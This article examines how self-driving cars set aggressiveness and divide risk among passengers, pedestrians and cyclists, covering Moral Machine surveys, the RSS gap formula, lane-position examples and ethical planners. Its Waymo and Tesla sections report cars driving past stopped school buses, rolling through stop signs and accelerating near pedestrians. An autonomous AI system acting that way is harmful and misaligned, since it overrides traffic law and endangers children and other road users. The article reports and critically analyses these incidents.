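# How self-driving cars behave: driving aggressiveness and the distribution of risk

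## What the 2019 agenda asked and what the Moral Machine had measured

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, with no human driver responsible at the time. The software sets the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle in front, the room it gives a cyclist and when it goes first at a junction. Each setting slightly changes how soon the passengers arrive, and also affects how likely somebody is to get hurt. Aggressiveness is how much a car reduces other people's safety margins (the distance or time left to avoid a collision if something goes wrong), or takes priority from them, to make progress. The distribution of risk is how the total risk of a manoeuvre is divided among passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, where risk means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.

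*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), published in *Nature* that April, proposed a new field of research. Its 23 authors came from computer science, economics, biology, psychology and political science. The paper's examples of questions that scientists ought to answer include two about self-driving cars: how aggressively a car overtakes other vehicles, and how it divides risk between its passengers and pedestrians.

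Three of the 23 had already spent years on a narrower version of the second question. They had asked the public what a car should do in an unavoidable-crash dilemma, where someone will certainly be harmed and the car's action only determines who. People often call this a trolley problem, after the philosophers' puzzle about a runaway tram that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one.

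### Why watch a car from outside

The 2019 paper uses "machine behaviour" to mean the empirical study of what machines do in their environment, as distinct from how well they perform the task they were built for. Engineers mostly test task performance, such as whether a car can find its way in all kinds of weather. Such tests don't measure how close the car comes to cyclists when it passes them.

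One reason to study AI systems from the outside is that companies keep their source code, models and training data secret. Outsiders can often see only a system's inputs and outputs, which for a self-driving car are the street and the path the car takes through it.

But Rahwan and colleagues also argued that publishing the code would not be enough to explain how a machine behaves. A short program can train a system so complex that its own makers cannot say how it reaches an output, and machines that interact with other agents do things that nobody could have predicted precisely. Overtaking seems a fair example, since the outcome depends partly on the other driver. This unpredictability does not make the car a moral agent. Rahwan and colleagues compared studying machines to studying dogs. The owner is responsible when a dog bites, but it is still useful to know which dogs bite.

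The 2019 agenda organises the work using a scheme from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), who distinguished four ways of explaining why an animal does something. The same four kinds of explanation can be applied to a car that overtakes a slow van with little room to spare.

The mechanism is whatever produces the manoeuvre at that moment. It includes the driving policy (the algorithm that turns a traffic situation into a path and a speed), how finely the sensors resolve the van, whether the software classifies it correctly, and how quickly the steering responds. Two cars with the same policy and different sensors might well overtake differently. Development is how the car came to drive this way, through the engineers' design choices, the data they trained it on, the hardware they swapped, and the updates they sent out after the sale.

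Function concerns what the behaviour does for the people who build, buy or use the car, and hence why it spreads or disappears. Here the authors' own example goes straight to passengers and pedestrians. In a market without outside regulation, they wrote, cars that do not put their own passengers first may attract fewer buyers and sell less. Evolution, finally, is the history that a design carries with it. Companies reuse old components and may share software for detecting objects or planning paths, while patents and privacy law limit the copying. The contrast with animals is sharpest at this point, because one software update can carry a changed behaviour to millions of cars at once. A human driver who takes to cutting in closer changes one car. (The robotaxi company Waymo has since changed the driving style of its cars.)

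The paper also separates two ways of studying individual machines. A researcher can follow one machine across different conditions, such as the same car in light and heavy traffic, or before and after an update. A researcher can also compare different machines in the same condition, and the paper suggests doing this with the overtaking patterns of autonomous vehicles. It reports no measurements of overtaking, and for its claim about sales it cites a set of surveys that three of its authors had published in 2016.

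### The surveys of 2016

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each 25 cents. They excluded people who failed an attention check, typically a tenth of a sample, which left 1,928 participants. In the scenarios, protecting the car's passengers conflicted with protecting people on the road.

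| Survey | People | What they judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | One passenger against ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | A passenger against 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice for one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car, with a family member imagined on board | Median likelihood of buying: 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises casualties |
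| 4 | 267 | 100 points to share out among algorithms | Killing the passenger to save ten: median 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | A law enforcing the sacrifice | Average support below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car under such a law | Median likelihood of buying: 59 without the law, 21 with it |

People approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater number, and wanted others to have them, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. Economists call this a social dilemma, because everyone would be better off if all complied, but each person has a reason not to. The usual remedy is a rule that binds everybody, but Bonnefon and colleagues suspected that it could backfire here. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and a law about rare dilemmas puts buyers off, more people may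 die from slower adoption than the law saves.

That argument relies on survey answers about buying a product the respondents had never seen, and the paper warned that the gap in the last survey reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last. The question was also about buying a car, and someone who hails a robotaxi doesn't choose its software.

The 23% in the second survey is the only figure here from a dilemma with one life on each side. Most respondents did not want the car to kill its passenger to save one pedestrian. This may reflect a preference for passengers, but some respondents may simply have disliked the swerve, because in the dilemmas that the paper describes, the car sacrifices its passenger by swerving and kills the pedestrian by staying on course. To distinguish these explanations, a study has to vary who dies independently of whether the car swerves,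 as the Moral Machine did.

### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine is a website that some of the same researchers opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes how a visitor sees a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and chooses whether it stays on course and kills one group of characters or swerves and kills another. Each group has one to five members, drawn from twenty characters that include a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. A session has 13 such choices. The site went viral, and the team collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

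The scenarios varied nine attributes. Six of them each served as the main subject of some dilemmas: species (humans or pets), the number of characters, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The other three varied at random in every such dilemma: whether the car had to swerve to spare a given group, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether a group was inside the car or on the road. Awad and colleagues explain in the supplement that some dilemmas set passengers against pedestrians, with a concrete barrier in the car's way to show how the passengers would die, and others set pedestrians against pedestrians.

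This randomisation lets the analyst isolate each attribute. For pedestrians and passengers the quantity of interest is

ΔP = P(spared, given that the character is a pedestrian) − P(spared, given that the character is a passenger),

averaged over everything else in the scenarios. A value of zero would mean that being on foot made no difference to a character's chances. For age, Awad and colleagues report a ΔP of 0.49 in favour of the young. Since one of the two groups must die, that works out at the younger group surviving in about three dilemmas out of four. Age was one of the three strongest preferences, with sparing humans over pets and sparing more lives over fewer. The preferences for law-abiding, higher-status, fitter and female characters were smaller but clear.

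The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was weak. Awad and colleagues classed it, along with the preference for a car that does not change direction, among those that seem too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates. They sorted 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters, which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The clusters differed considerably over age and social status, but the slight preference for pedestrians was about the same in all three.

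The most-discussed moral question about self-driving cars is whether they should protect their passengers or people outside. The largest survey ever run on it found that people barely lean either way. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), however, cites a 2021 study by Liu and Liu, whose participants favoured cars that protect their occupants whatever the harm to others. An official German ethics commission took a firmer position than the public in its 2017 guidelines, which say that those who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who do not. This appears to favour people outside the car.

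It is unclear how much weight the website's results deserve. Its visitors were self-selected, and the authors could say only that they probably resembled the internet-connected, technology-minded people likely to use such cars first. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, pointed out in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that respondents favoured some unethical choices, such as sparing dogs over criminals.

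### The objection that people want equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose whom a self-driving car would kill, and could not answer that it should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this forced choice produced much of the apparent preference for treating people unequally. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to two groups. One group had two options, as on the website, and its answers closely matched the original results. The other could also choose to treat both kinds of people equally. When the choice involved men and women, 87.7% of the first group saved the women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

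Equal treatment was the most frequent answer for seven of the eight attributes tested, including passengers versus pedestrians. The exception was whether to save many people or few.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accepted that their users could not state a wish for equality in the dilemmas, but they distrusted the wording of the new option. The first two options said "kill" and the third did not. The same policy would sound much worse if it were described as killing children and the elderly indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering version in a second study, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness and status. But Awad and colleagues noted that on half of the questions, the share choosing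 equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points between the two studies. That is a large drop for a change in wording, though the objection still holds for gender at least.

The reply also included unpublished data. After their 13 choices, Moral Machine users could adjust nine sliders, one for each attribute, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Each slider's starting position was based on the user's own choices, which might have anchored people, but 585,531 users, more than 99% of those who saw the page, moved at least one. Their answers confirmed the strong preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for those crossing legally. But people who had spared executives over the homeless in the dilemmas said, when asked directly, that social status should not count.

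On the slider between passengers and pedestrians, people most often chose the midpoint. The two camps disagree about children and the elderly, but they agree that people who are asked directly, and can choose equal treatment, most often say a car should favour neither passengers nor pedestrians.

### Harm that is only possible

It is hard to say what a car that favours neither would do on an ordinary street. The Moral Machine's dilemmas help little because they treat harm as certain: whoever the car hits dies, and whoever it spares lives. Awad and colleagues called this certainty technologically unrealistic but said they had needed it to keep the project tractable. Early in the same paper, they observed that cases in which harm is "not inevitable, but just possible" are more common, and that cars will have to divide the risk among the people on the road in those cases too.

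Bonnefon and colleagues had pointed out the same gap two years before, using the example of a car that can avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall. The car's passenger is more likely to survive hitting the wall than the rider is to survive being hit by the car. With invented numbers, staying on course might give the rider a 10% chance of dying and the passenger none, while swerving gives the passenger a 2% chance and the rider none. Swerving cuts the expected deaths from 0.10 to 0.02, but it puts all of the remaining risk on the passenger, who was in no danger before. Someone who counts both lives equally and cares only about the total will want the car to swerve. Others may count both lives equally and still object, because they think nobody should have to take on a new danger for a stranger's sake.

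These two people would give the same answers to the forced choices. Each answer shows which group someone would rather see die, but gives little indication of how large a reduction in one person's risk they think would justify a small increase in another's. Later surveys have covered everyday risk of this kind.

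## Driving aggressiveness: what it is, how it is set and how it has changed

On an ordinary street, a car adds to or takes from other people's safety margins every few seconds, and an observer with a camera can measure by how much. Five quantities cover most of what people mean when they call driving aggressive:

- the time gap to the vehicle ahead, which is the distance divided by the following car's speed
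- the gap the car accepts when it merges, overtakes or turns across traffic
- the sideways distance it leaves when it passes a cyclist, a pedestrian or a parked car
- its speed when people are close by
- how often, and how early, it yields to someone at a crossing

A car drives more aggressively when it leaves shorter gaps, goes faster near people or yields less. A car that gives cyclists two metres may still follow other cars closely, so an overall score would depend on the weight given to each measure.

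Aggressive driving is also different from illegal driving and from dangerous driving. A car that crosses a double yellow line to get past a stopped delivery truck breaks a rule, but if the view is clear and the oncoming lane is empty, the manoeuvre may be quite safe and takes nothing from anybody. A car that signals, changes lanes and settles 15 metres in front of another car at the same speed may well be driving legally, but the driver behind loses much of their safety margin and may get a fright. Whether they are in real danger depends on how fast they react and whether the car in front has to brake.

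The industry calls an acceptable degree of aggressiveness "assertive". Engineers have to give the software a number for the line between assertive and aggressive driving, but *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a paper on formal rules for self-driving cars, treats that line as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

### Aggressiveness as a setting

One published rule shows where such numbers come from. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology. They wanted to guarantee that a self-driving car never causes a crash, while leaving it agile enough to be useful. The simplest part of the model is the minimum distance to a car ahead in the same lane:

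d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here d is the gap between the rear car's front end and the front car's back end. If the formula comes out negative, the minimum is zero. The other symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ (rho), the response time, during which the rear car has not yet begun to brake
- a, the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time
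- b, the braking that the rear car will at least manage afterwards
- B, the hardest braking that it expects from the front car

The formula describes a bad case, in which the front car brakes as hard as can be expected and the rear car speeds up for the length of its response time before it brakes too. The terms v_r·ρ and ½·a·ρ² add up to the distance the rear car covers before braking, and (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2b) is the distance it then needs to stop. The formula subtracts v_f²/(2B), the distance the front car travels while braking to a stop.

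For two cars travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06, or 25.7 metres. The table shows how the gap changes when an engineer alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m | 1.7 s |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 15.0 m | 1.0 s |
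| The front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 21.0 m | 1.4 s |
| The response time is 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 38.1 m | 2.5 s |
| The front car can stop instantly | 39.8 m | 2.7 s |

An assumption about the car's own brakes shortens the gap by more than ten metres. If the brakes then deliver only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, a car following at 15 metres will hit the one in front in the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that cautious assumptions hold true more often but lead to extremely defensive driving, and that traffic cannot flow normally if a car treats every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly. They argued that regulators should set the values, because these define what each driver may assume about everyone else.

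The same arithmetic applies when a self-driving car cuts in, but the self-driving car is now in front, and the response time and braking in the formula are those of the driver behind. If the software assumes that driver will brake at 6 m/s², the car can move in 15 metres ahead of them. If the driver needs a full second to react and brakes at 4 m/s², they need a gap of 38.1 metres.

The model also allows a car to make others brake for it. One of its five informal rules is that right of way is given, not taken, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would let a car without priority merge at a junction as long as the car with priority can stop in time. They considered this crucial in dense traffic. They rejected the stricter rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because a car following it would block the road.

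Developers can set the style without a formula by recording human drivers and training a neural network to predict what the human did next in each situation. The network tends to reproduce the gaps those drivers kept, along with their bad habits unless somebody removes those habits from the data. To change the style, developers change the examples, or reward progress more and closeness less in further training. The software may then have no single number for following distance, and the practical way to find the distance is to watch the car. Developers can also combine the approaches by using a formula to check what a learned motion planner proposes (the planner is the part of the software that compares possible paths and speeds and picks one). Some research planners also weigh each person's risk separately.

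### Waymo's change of style

Waymo's robotaxis used to have a reputation for being too polite. According to *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Waymo in San Francisco would wait if it reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, and it would reliably let others in. One regular passenger avoided taking them downtown after she spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it.

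In the Wall Street Journal article, published on 2 December 2025, Waymo confirmed that it had changed the cars on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" because it needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He also said that road rules sometimes conflict. For example, a driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, so Waymo's cars now go around a stopped delivery truck as a human would.

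Other people's accounts involve more than delivery trucks. A driver saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. The passenger who used to avoid them downtown now thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass closer to other cars than a human would. A pedestrian said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared the front of it on a crosswalk. Bindley described one that went through a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. In September police in San Bruno, south of the city, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not ticket it, because California law did not yet let them cite a car with no driver. In a second-hand account, a car rolled through a stop sign, but Waymo said its cars are designed to stop fully.

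It seems safe to conclude that the cars' driving style became pushier, because Waymo's confirmation agrees with reports from a passenger, a pedestrian and other drivers. These reports are anecdotes, and people who have heard that the cars are now pushier are more likely to notice pushy driving. None of these people measured a gap or a speed, so we don't know how much the style changed.

### Whether a city car has to be assertive

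The case for assertive driving rests on two premises, that a passive car holds up everyone behind it and that other road users take advantage of it once they learn it will always give way. If both are true, passive driving has a downside for the public, and the car may never get through a busy junction.

The claim that cautious cars block traffic is plausible. One passenger sat behind the furniture for several minutes, and under the formula, a car with very cautious assumptions would leave gaps too large for city streets. But neither Ludwick nor Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues backed the claim with traffic measurements. Assertive cars can also block a street. In December 2025, according to MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood*, three Waymos got stuck facing one another on a dead-end road in San Francisco and shut the residents in. Two of the cars appeared to have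 touched. This is one incident, and there is no sign that the new style caused it.

The claim about exploitation has less support. It makes sense in theory, because someone who is certain that a car will stop risks little by stepping out in front of it. But a reporter for Tech Brew (2023) who took five Waymo rides in San Francisco that June saw drivers and pedestrians keep well away from the cars, apparently because they did not know what the cars would do. Five rides are weak evidence, and people may have grown bolder once they were used to the cars. A company that wanted to make this argument could use its camera footage to count how often people cut in front of its cars compared with human-driven ones.

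Even if both premises hold, they justify only some of the behavior people reported. Going around a stopped truck frees the traffic behind, but pulling away the moment a pedestrian is clear of the bumper saves the passenger perhaps a second and puts the pedestrian at risk. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes doesn't show that the rest is justified either, because the company cited 100 million driverless miles to Bindley, and its fleet had passed that total by July 2025, before the tunnel and the U-turn.

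### The school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, which it signals with flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it highly likely that there had been similar incidents.

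The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, including one while a student was crossing the street. Waymo announced a software recall in December but refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company believed it had already fixed the problem.

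Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its software includes features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding up the bus and drove on to get out of its way. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction that makes staying stopped for the flashing lights take precedence. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

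The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the Austin district had counted 24, the latest on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the 12 January violation. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

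On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymos. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency has kept the total confidential, which makes "most" hard to interpret. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was probably much longer, so the rate of incidents may still have fallen. But the fix clearly did not end the problem. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

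No published evidence shows that the assertive policy caused these violations. Waymo blamed a feature meant to keep its cars out of other vehicles' way, combined with bad predictions, and a human's wrong answer sent the car past the bus on 12 January. The timing is suspicious because the faulty release spread in the same month as the tunnel and U-turn incidents. Waymo also defends assertiveness in similar terms, as a way to avoid obstructing people. However, its recall filing mentioned no change in driving style. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for every relevant design change since March 2020 and the reason for each, so the agency may be able to say more. Passing the bus was aggressive even if it came from a misplaced attempt at courtesy, because the car took priority that belonged to a child stepping off.

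### Tesla lets the user choose

Waymo decides how its cars drive, and passengers can't change it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, lets that person choose from several driving profiles. CarExpert reported that one early profile, "Assertive", followed the car in front more closely and changed lanes more often. It could also roll through stop signs.

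In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla described a function that let its cars cross an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without halting. It worked only if the user had enabled it in the profile settings, the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla introduced the function in October 2020. In January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, it agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function. It knew of no related collisions. Tesla had deliberately programmed the cars to break the law, but only when nobody seemed near enough to be hurt. That precaution would have failed if the software missed a cyclist, and Tesla acknowledged that the function might raise the risk of a collision.

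The "Mad Max" profile followed in October 2025. Tesla said in its release note, reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, that the profile would drive faster and change lanes more often than the existing "Hurry" profile. Tesla also reposted a description of the car weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace", according to Carrier Management (2025). NHTSA said that it had contacted the company for more information and that the human driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic law. The agency was already investigating traffic violations by Tesla's system, in about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) dates the start of that investigation to 7 October, before the profile appeared.

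A menu of driving styles is flawed because the person who picks the profile gets the faster trip, while nearby drivers and pedestrians lose some of their safety margin and have no say. Regulators can hold that person responsible in a supervised car, but not in Tesla's own robotaxis, which are meant to drive themselves. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) summarises a petition alleging that these robotaxis speed past schools. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA began evaluating the petition in October 2026 and has yet to decide whether to investigate.

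### Nobody has compared the companies

In 2019, Rahwan and colleagues called for comparisons of overtaking. Seven years later, no study seems to have measured gaps, passing distances or overtaking for several companies' driverless cars on the same streets. Recalls and news stories can't show whether a Waymo drives more aggressively than a Tesla or a human, because they record the times when somebody noticed something wrong but don't count the ordinary manoeuvres in between.

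Such a study would not need the companies' permission. A camera above a busy junction could record the gap each car accepts and how close it comes to pedestrians, and researchers could compare cars that passed in similar traffic. Cars that share software would be easier to study than human drivers. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, argued in a regulatory filing that if 200 Waymos have the same skills, one car's mistake could count as 200. By the same reasoning, a few hundred passes by a few cars could show how the whole fleet drives, at least until the next software update. Privately owned Teslas would be harder to study because researchers would also need to know which driving profile each driver had picked.

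## How a car's manoeuvres divide risk among people on the road

Two manoeuvres can have the same total risk, summed over everyone near the car, but divide it among those people very differently.

Even a car's position in its lane affects how risk is divided. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, gives the example of a car beside a painted bicycle lane. Moving away from the bicycle lane makes the car less likely to hit a cyclist but more likely to hit oncoming traffic. Braking similarly shifts risk between the car in front and the car behind. A self-driving car has to be somewhere in its lane, so its software divides the risk even if nobody at the company has thought about it.

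### A worked example

Suppose an empty self-driving car drives between a car with four people on its left and a cyclist on its right, and any collision kills everyone involved. In the middle, it has the same small probability p of hitting either neighbour. If it moves a distance x to the right, the probabilities become

- p·e^(−x/s) for the car on the left
- p·e^(x/s) for the cyclist on the right

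where s is a distance that sets how quickly the risk changes. The formula is invented, but its shape is plausible, because moving closer to something raises the risk by more than moving away lowers it.

The total probability of a collision is lowest in the middle, at 2p. Expected deaths there are 4p + p = 5p. Expected deaths are lowest where e^(2x/s) = 4, which gives x = 0.69s. If s is half a metre, that position is about 35 centimetres closer to the cyclist. Moving there raises the total probability of a collision to 2.5p but lowers expected deaths to 4p. The risk to each person in the other car halves, and the cyclist's risk doubles.

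If the self-driving car carries one passenger, a collision on the left kills five people and one on the right kills two, so the position with the fewest expected deaths moves back to x = 0.46s. Expected deaths there are about 10% lower than in the middle. The passenger's risk is about 11% higher, because the passenger is in every collision and the car has more collisions at that position. The cyclist's risk is 58% higher.

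Four principles could guide the choice of position:

- **Fewest collisions:** make any collision as unlikely as possible.
- **Least total harm:** make the sum of everyone's risk as small as possible.
- **Equal risk:** make the differences between people's risks as small as possible.
- **Protecting the worst-off:** make the highest risk that any one person faces as small as possible.

So far, only the principle of least total harm moves the car out of the middle. That changes if the cyclist is more likely to die in a collision than the people in the other car. In the second row of the table, the self-driving car is empty again and the cyclist still dies in any collision, but each person in the other car dies in only one collision out of four.

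| Case | Fewest collisions | Least total harm | Equal risk | Protecting the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty car, everyone in a collision dies | Middle | 0.69s towards the cyclist | Middle | Middle |
| Empty car, people in the other car usually survive | Middle | Middle | 0.69s away from the cyclist | 0.69s away from the cyclist |
| One passenger, everyone in a collision dies | Middle | 0.46s towards the cyclist | Impossible, but closest in the middle | Middle |

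In the second case, giving the cyclist more room protects the cyclist but raises the expected number of deaths from 2p to 2.5p.

Equalising risk and protecting the worst-off lead to the same choice in every row, but they are different aims. Suppose a car can either expose a driver and a cyclist to a risk of three in a million each, or expose the driver to one in a million and the cyclist to two in a million. Someone who cared only about equality would choose the first option, which is worse for both.

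### What Google and Waymo patented

Google, where Waymo began, patented software for choosing a car's position within its lane (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013). *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* describes how the system works out how much room to leave each nearby object, gives each distance a weight and adjusts the car's path accordingly. It leaves more room for large trucks, because they tend to wobble, and for motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians, because a collision would hurt them more. It can treat a distance as either mandatory or optional.

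The extra room beside a truck mainly protects the car's own passengers, while the extra room beside a cyclist mainly protects the cyclist. When the car has a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other, the weights determine whether the passengers or the cyclist gets less protection.

Another Google patent, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), covers moves that a car makes to see better, such as changing lanes when a truck hides a traffic light. The software lists the bad events that the move might cause, multiplies the probability of each by its severity and adds up the results. It then subtracts this total from the value of the information, and the car makes the move if the score is high enough. The bad events include hitting a pedestrian and annoying the passengers or people in other cars. In August 2022, Waymo obtained another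 patent in this family, with the same inventors and title.

This is the principle of least total harm, with convenience also counted. The sum doesn't account for who bears the risk, so a useful enough view of the traffic light could justify a slightly higher risk to a pedestrian, unless the company sets the severity of hitting pedestrians very high. Patents are weak evidence about real cars, though, because companies patent many things they never use.

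### A planner with several principles

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich wrote a motion planner that combines several principles and published its code. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, described how it works, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2023. The planner repeats four steps many times during a drive:

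1. It generates many possible paths and calculates each road user's risk on each path.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if there is nothing better.
3. It gives each path in the best available level a cost, which combines risk, progress and comfort. If no path is fully valid, only risk counts.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step, then starts again.

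The second step can prevent the car from overtaking. If passing a group of cyclists would exceed the limit and the car can stay behind them, it does so, however much time passing would save.

To calculate risk, the planner uses a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. This gives a probability of collision. The harm comes from a model fitted to US crash records, which estimates the chance of a serious injury. It depends mostly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. When A collides with B, the change for A is

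Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If an 1,800 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. The model also treats people without a vehicle around them separately. It ignores age, gender and damage to property.

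The risk part of the cost is

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

where the w's are weights and the other terms are as follows:

- J_B is the average risk of everyone in the scene, so it stands for least total harm.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between two people.
- J_M depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- J_R is a discount for people who are responsible for the risk.

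J_M is an odd way to protect the worst-off because it ignores probability. In the first case of the lane example, every collision is fatal, so J_M would be the same wherever the car drove and would give no guidance.

The discount is more controversial. The planner gives less weight, but never zero, to the risk of someone who breaks a traffic rule. People in motor vehicles also get a small discount, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues hoped the discount for rule-breaking would discourage pedestrians from running in front of cars they know will stop. But it can only discourage people who know about it, and a child chasing a ball into the road will not. The researchers acknowledged that software has limited information about why someone is in the road, and might not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

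They tested the planner, without the discount, in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not consider risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group.

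Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The self-driving car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other road users faced clearly lower risk under the ethical one, and pedestrians and cyclists benefited most. They still faced more risk than people in vehicles because collisions hurt them more.

The planner calculated these risks with its own model and was built to reduce them. The injuries in the simulated crashes are a better test, and the ethical planner's advantage was smaller there. The ethical and selfish planners did similar harm to other road users as a whole. The researchers attributed this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Engineers can therefore write these principles into software, but it is less clear how many injuries that would prevent.

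### Overtaking through a blind spot

A self-driving car can plan to overtake a slower car through that driver's blind spot and cut in ahead, without the driver knowing what it is about to do. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that planners should estimate the risk from each road user's point of view. The self-driving car may calculate that the manoeuvre is low-risk while the people in the slower car feel in danger. Their fear may be justified, because a driver who hasn't seen a car coming is less ready to brake for it.

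The planner has three settings. The egoistic setting counts the risk from the self-driving car's point of view, the altruistic one counts it from everyone else's, and the collective one takes the average. The risk estimate for another driver depends partly on how uncertain that driver is likely to be about what the self-driving car will do next.

In 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a US highway, the collective setting raised the self-driving car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the egoistic setting, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting produced the highest total risk of the three, because it put the self-driving car in much more danger than the collective setting did without helping others much more.

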